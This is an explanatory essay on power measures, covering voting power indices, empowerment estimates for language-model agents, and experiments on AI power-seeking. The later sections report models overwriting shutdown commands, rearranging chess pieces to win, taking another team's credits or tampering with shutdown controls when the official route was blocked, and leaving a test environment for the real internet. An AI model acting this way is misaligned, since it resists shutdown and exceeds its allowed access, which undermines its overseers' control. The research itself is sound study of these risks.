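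Felsenthal and Machover disagree with their critic Max Albert about what an observer who knows nothing about a group of 20 voters should assume. If every combination of votes is equally likely, the voters split 10–10 with a probability of 17.6%. Albert suggested that the observer could just as well treat every total from 0 to 20 yes votes as equally likely, which lowers the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%. Felsenthal and Machover's *The voting power approach* (2003) rejects this because the votes can split evenly in 184,756 ways but can all be yes in only one.

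But Albert's assumption also treats the voters equally, and it makes the probability of a decisive vote exactly 1/n in an electorate with an odd number of voters n, which is much closer to the election data. Symmetry between voters therefore doesn't determine how much power each has, just as a symmetric draw of goals didn't determine which travel agency most travellers would choose.

Felsenthal and Machover also argue that their theory can make testable predictions. Under the voting rule agreed at Nice for an EU of 27 members, a proposal would very rarely pass if members voted at random. They therefore predicted that the Council would tend towards deadlock unless it considerably lowered the number of votes required. They concede that other theories might predict the same thing, so deadlock would not have been strong evidence for theirs.

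The index has done better in settings closer to its assumptions. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment in which people with blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms. The experimenters tried to exclude political influences other than vote trading. Two standard indices reflected the power of the blocks, while other indices and the share of votes did not.

Felsenthal and Machover also cite a 2002 study by Dennis Leech of large companies with a few big shareholders and very many small ones. The Banzhaf index matched experts' judgements of the big shareholders' power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did, which estimates each voter's share of a prize that the winners divide. These tests all concern whether an index measures influence, not whether anyone tries to get more of it.

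### Measuring the empowerment of AI agents

Empowerment, the measure from information theory, usually refers to the best use an agent could make of its actions. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) measure "effective empowerment", which depends on what the agent actually does. They pick a later moment at random, favouring nearer ones, and ask how much knowing the agent's present action improves a prediction of the state at that moment. They then average this over the states the agent visits.

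For example, suppose an agent goes through one of two doors and then stays in the room behind it.

| Situation | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|
| The agent takes each door half the time, and they lead to different rooms | 1 bit |
| The same, but the agent ends up in the wrong room 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Both doors lead to the same room | 0 bits |
| The doors lead to different rooms, but the agent always takes the left one | 0 bits |

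An agent that always takes the left door scores zero even if it could have gone right, because an observer learns nothing new from its choice. The score therefore depends on the mix of goals the agent has while researchers observe it. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals so their choices would vary, although the formula does not include the goals.

In a simple game, researchers can estimate empowerment by counting how often each action leads to each state. But language-model agents read and write text, so a program that counts would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. Song and colleagues developed a method called EELMA to deal with this.

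1. Run the agent many times, recording what it reads, what it does, and what it reads later.
2. Use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Train a network to pick out the text the agent really read later from a set of texts taken from other runs. Do this once with only the present text as a clue, and once with the agent's action as well.
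4. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the result.

Song and colleagues could also calculate empowerment directly in small grid games and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their estimates ranked states in a similar order to the direct calculations, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Rewording the descriptions made little difference in the grid, but in one test with the puzzle the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits when the true value was 0.295.

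### Does empowerment track success?

Theory gives a reason to expect a connection. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Vivek Myers and others, which shows that high empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward for a sufficiently patient agent. The theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state, that it picks better actions with exponentially higher probability, and that every way of distributing rewards over the states is equally likely. The last assumption is another symmetric draw of goals, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to an agent with a particular job.

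In the text games, modifying agents in ways that raised their empowerment also tended to raise their rewards. Agents that had to act without first writing out their reasoning lost 99% of their empowerment in the grid and 65% in the Tower of Hanoi, and they also did worse. Results were less consistent in more realistic environments.

| Environment | Relation between empowerment and reward |
|---|---|
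| Websites for coding projects, discussion and shop administration | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Shopping website | No clear relation |
| Airline customer service | Three models in the same order on both |
| Retail customer service | Weaker models had more empowerment |

Song and colleagues suggest that the shopping tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. In retail customer service, the models completed only 3% to 7% of tasks. The smaller models invented invalid commands, which raised their empowerment by producing a variety of error messages. On the discussion site, one model left the test environment for the real internet in about 40% of its runs, and its empowerment stayed high even though it failed its tasks.

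The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39 across all 16 combinations of model and website, and 0.71 across the six combinations in customer service. The corresponding correlations for the variety of states the agent visited were 0.16 and −0.71, so empowerment tracked reward better than variety alone. But 0.39 is too low for empowerment to replace a test of the task itself. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, and the difficulty of measuring agents that almost always fail may matter less with current models.

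One good option can also be worth more than several poor ones. Song and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who would do better in a salary negotiation with one strong offer than with several weak ones. POWER accounts for this in principle, because it counts the value of the best option under each possible goal.

Song and colleagues also used the measure in a case study of power-seeking. They turned off automatic login on the shop administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. The estimate can be negative even though true empowerment can't.

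The measure detected when the agent gained access to more of the site. We can infer little from this about whether the agent preferred more access, since it had to log in to do its tasks, and the standard prompt gave the address of the page with the passwords. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is seeking power.

### What AI agents choose

Experiments on power-seeking by AI systems usually record particular actions instead of calculating a measure of power. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, gives several examples. In one experiment, researchers told models to shut themselves down halfway through a series of maths problems, and the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command. In another, agents playing chess against a strong program occasionally rearranged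 the pieces in their own favour, especially after researchers told them they couldn't win by normal play.

Such actions can have several causes. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the shutdown experiment and found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the behaviour. A model may also play a role that the prompt suggests, or behave differently because it recognises a test.

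In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to separate some of these explanations. They gave ten models seven computing tasks like those an office assistant might have. In one task, a cloud service's budget is too small, and the agent has to keep the service from slowing down. The official solution is to use fewer resources and request an extension, while the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval. In two others, the shortcut is to interfere with controls that will shut down a training run or the computer the agent is using. A program then checked the files to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut.

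Each model did all eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table covers six of the versions, with 210 runs each.

| Version | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but the task is described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
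| Shortcut permitted | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted, but no help with the task | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The agents took a permitted shortcut far more often when it was useful, so permission alone can't explain their choices. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, while telling the agents that success was critical had none. But even when the shortcut was the only way to finish the task, they didn't take it in more than four runs out of five.

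Results varied greatly between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Small changes to the instructions also mattered. In a follow-up on three tasks, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did adding an approved way to report the problem. An overall rate such as 5.1% therefore depends heavily on which models, tasks and instructions the researchers include.

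Tarsney's inclusion result is weakest for agents that choose at random because they have no use for the extra options. The version with a permitted but useless shortcut is also relevant to this case. If the models had chosen at random, they would have taken the shortcut in about half of the 210 runs, but they took it in one. The comparison is inexact, because the shortcut required extra steps and inclusion may not rank the options. Still, it suggests that agents often do not take power when they have no use for it.

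Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also read the records of all 86 cases. In 83 of them, the agent took the shortcut to complete its task, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user. The agent clearly remarked on being in a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, though it might recognise a test without mentioning it. Learned habits, or a tendency to put the task before the rules, could also account for some of the results.

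Other recent experiments have had mixed results. Mia Hopman and colleagues reported in 2026 that agents rarely tried to preserve themselves or acquire resources in realistic scenarios, but that the results changed greatly when prompts encouraged the agents to act independently. In *PropensityBench*, a 2025 set of simulated scenarios, models under pressure often chose dangerous tools. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against comparing the rates directly, because the experiments count different kinds of behaviour.

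They also say that their results do not confirm instrumental convergence, because an action that helps with one task may not help with most final goals. They did not calculate a formal measure of power for the agents' options, and they mention no such measure in their account of earlier experiments. To test Tarsney's claim more directly, researchers would have to rank two positions by power, then offer the same choice between them to agents with many different final goals and count how many took the more powerful one. Researchers could use EELMA to help with the ranking if they estimated empowerment from separate runs.
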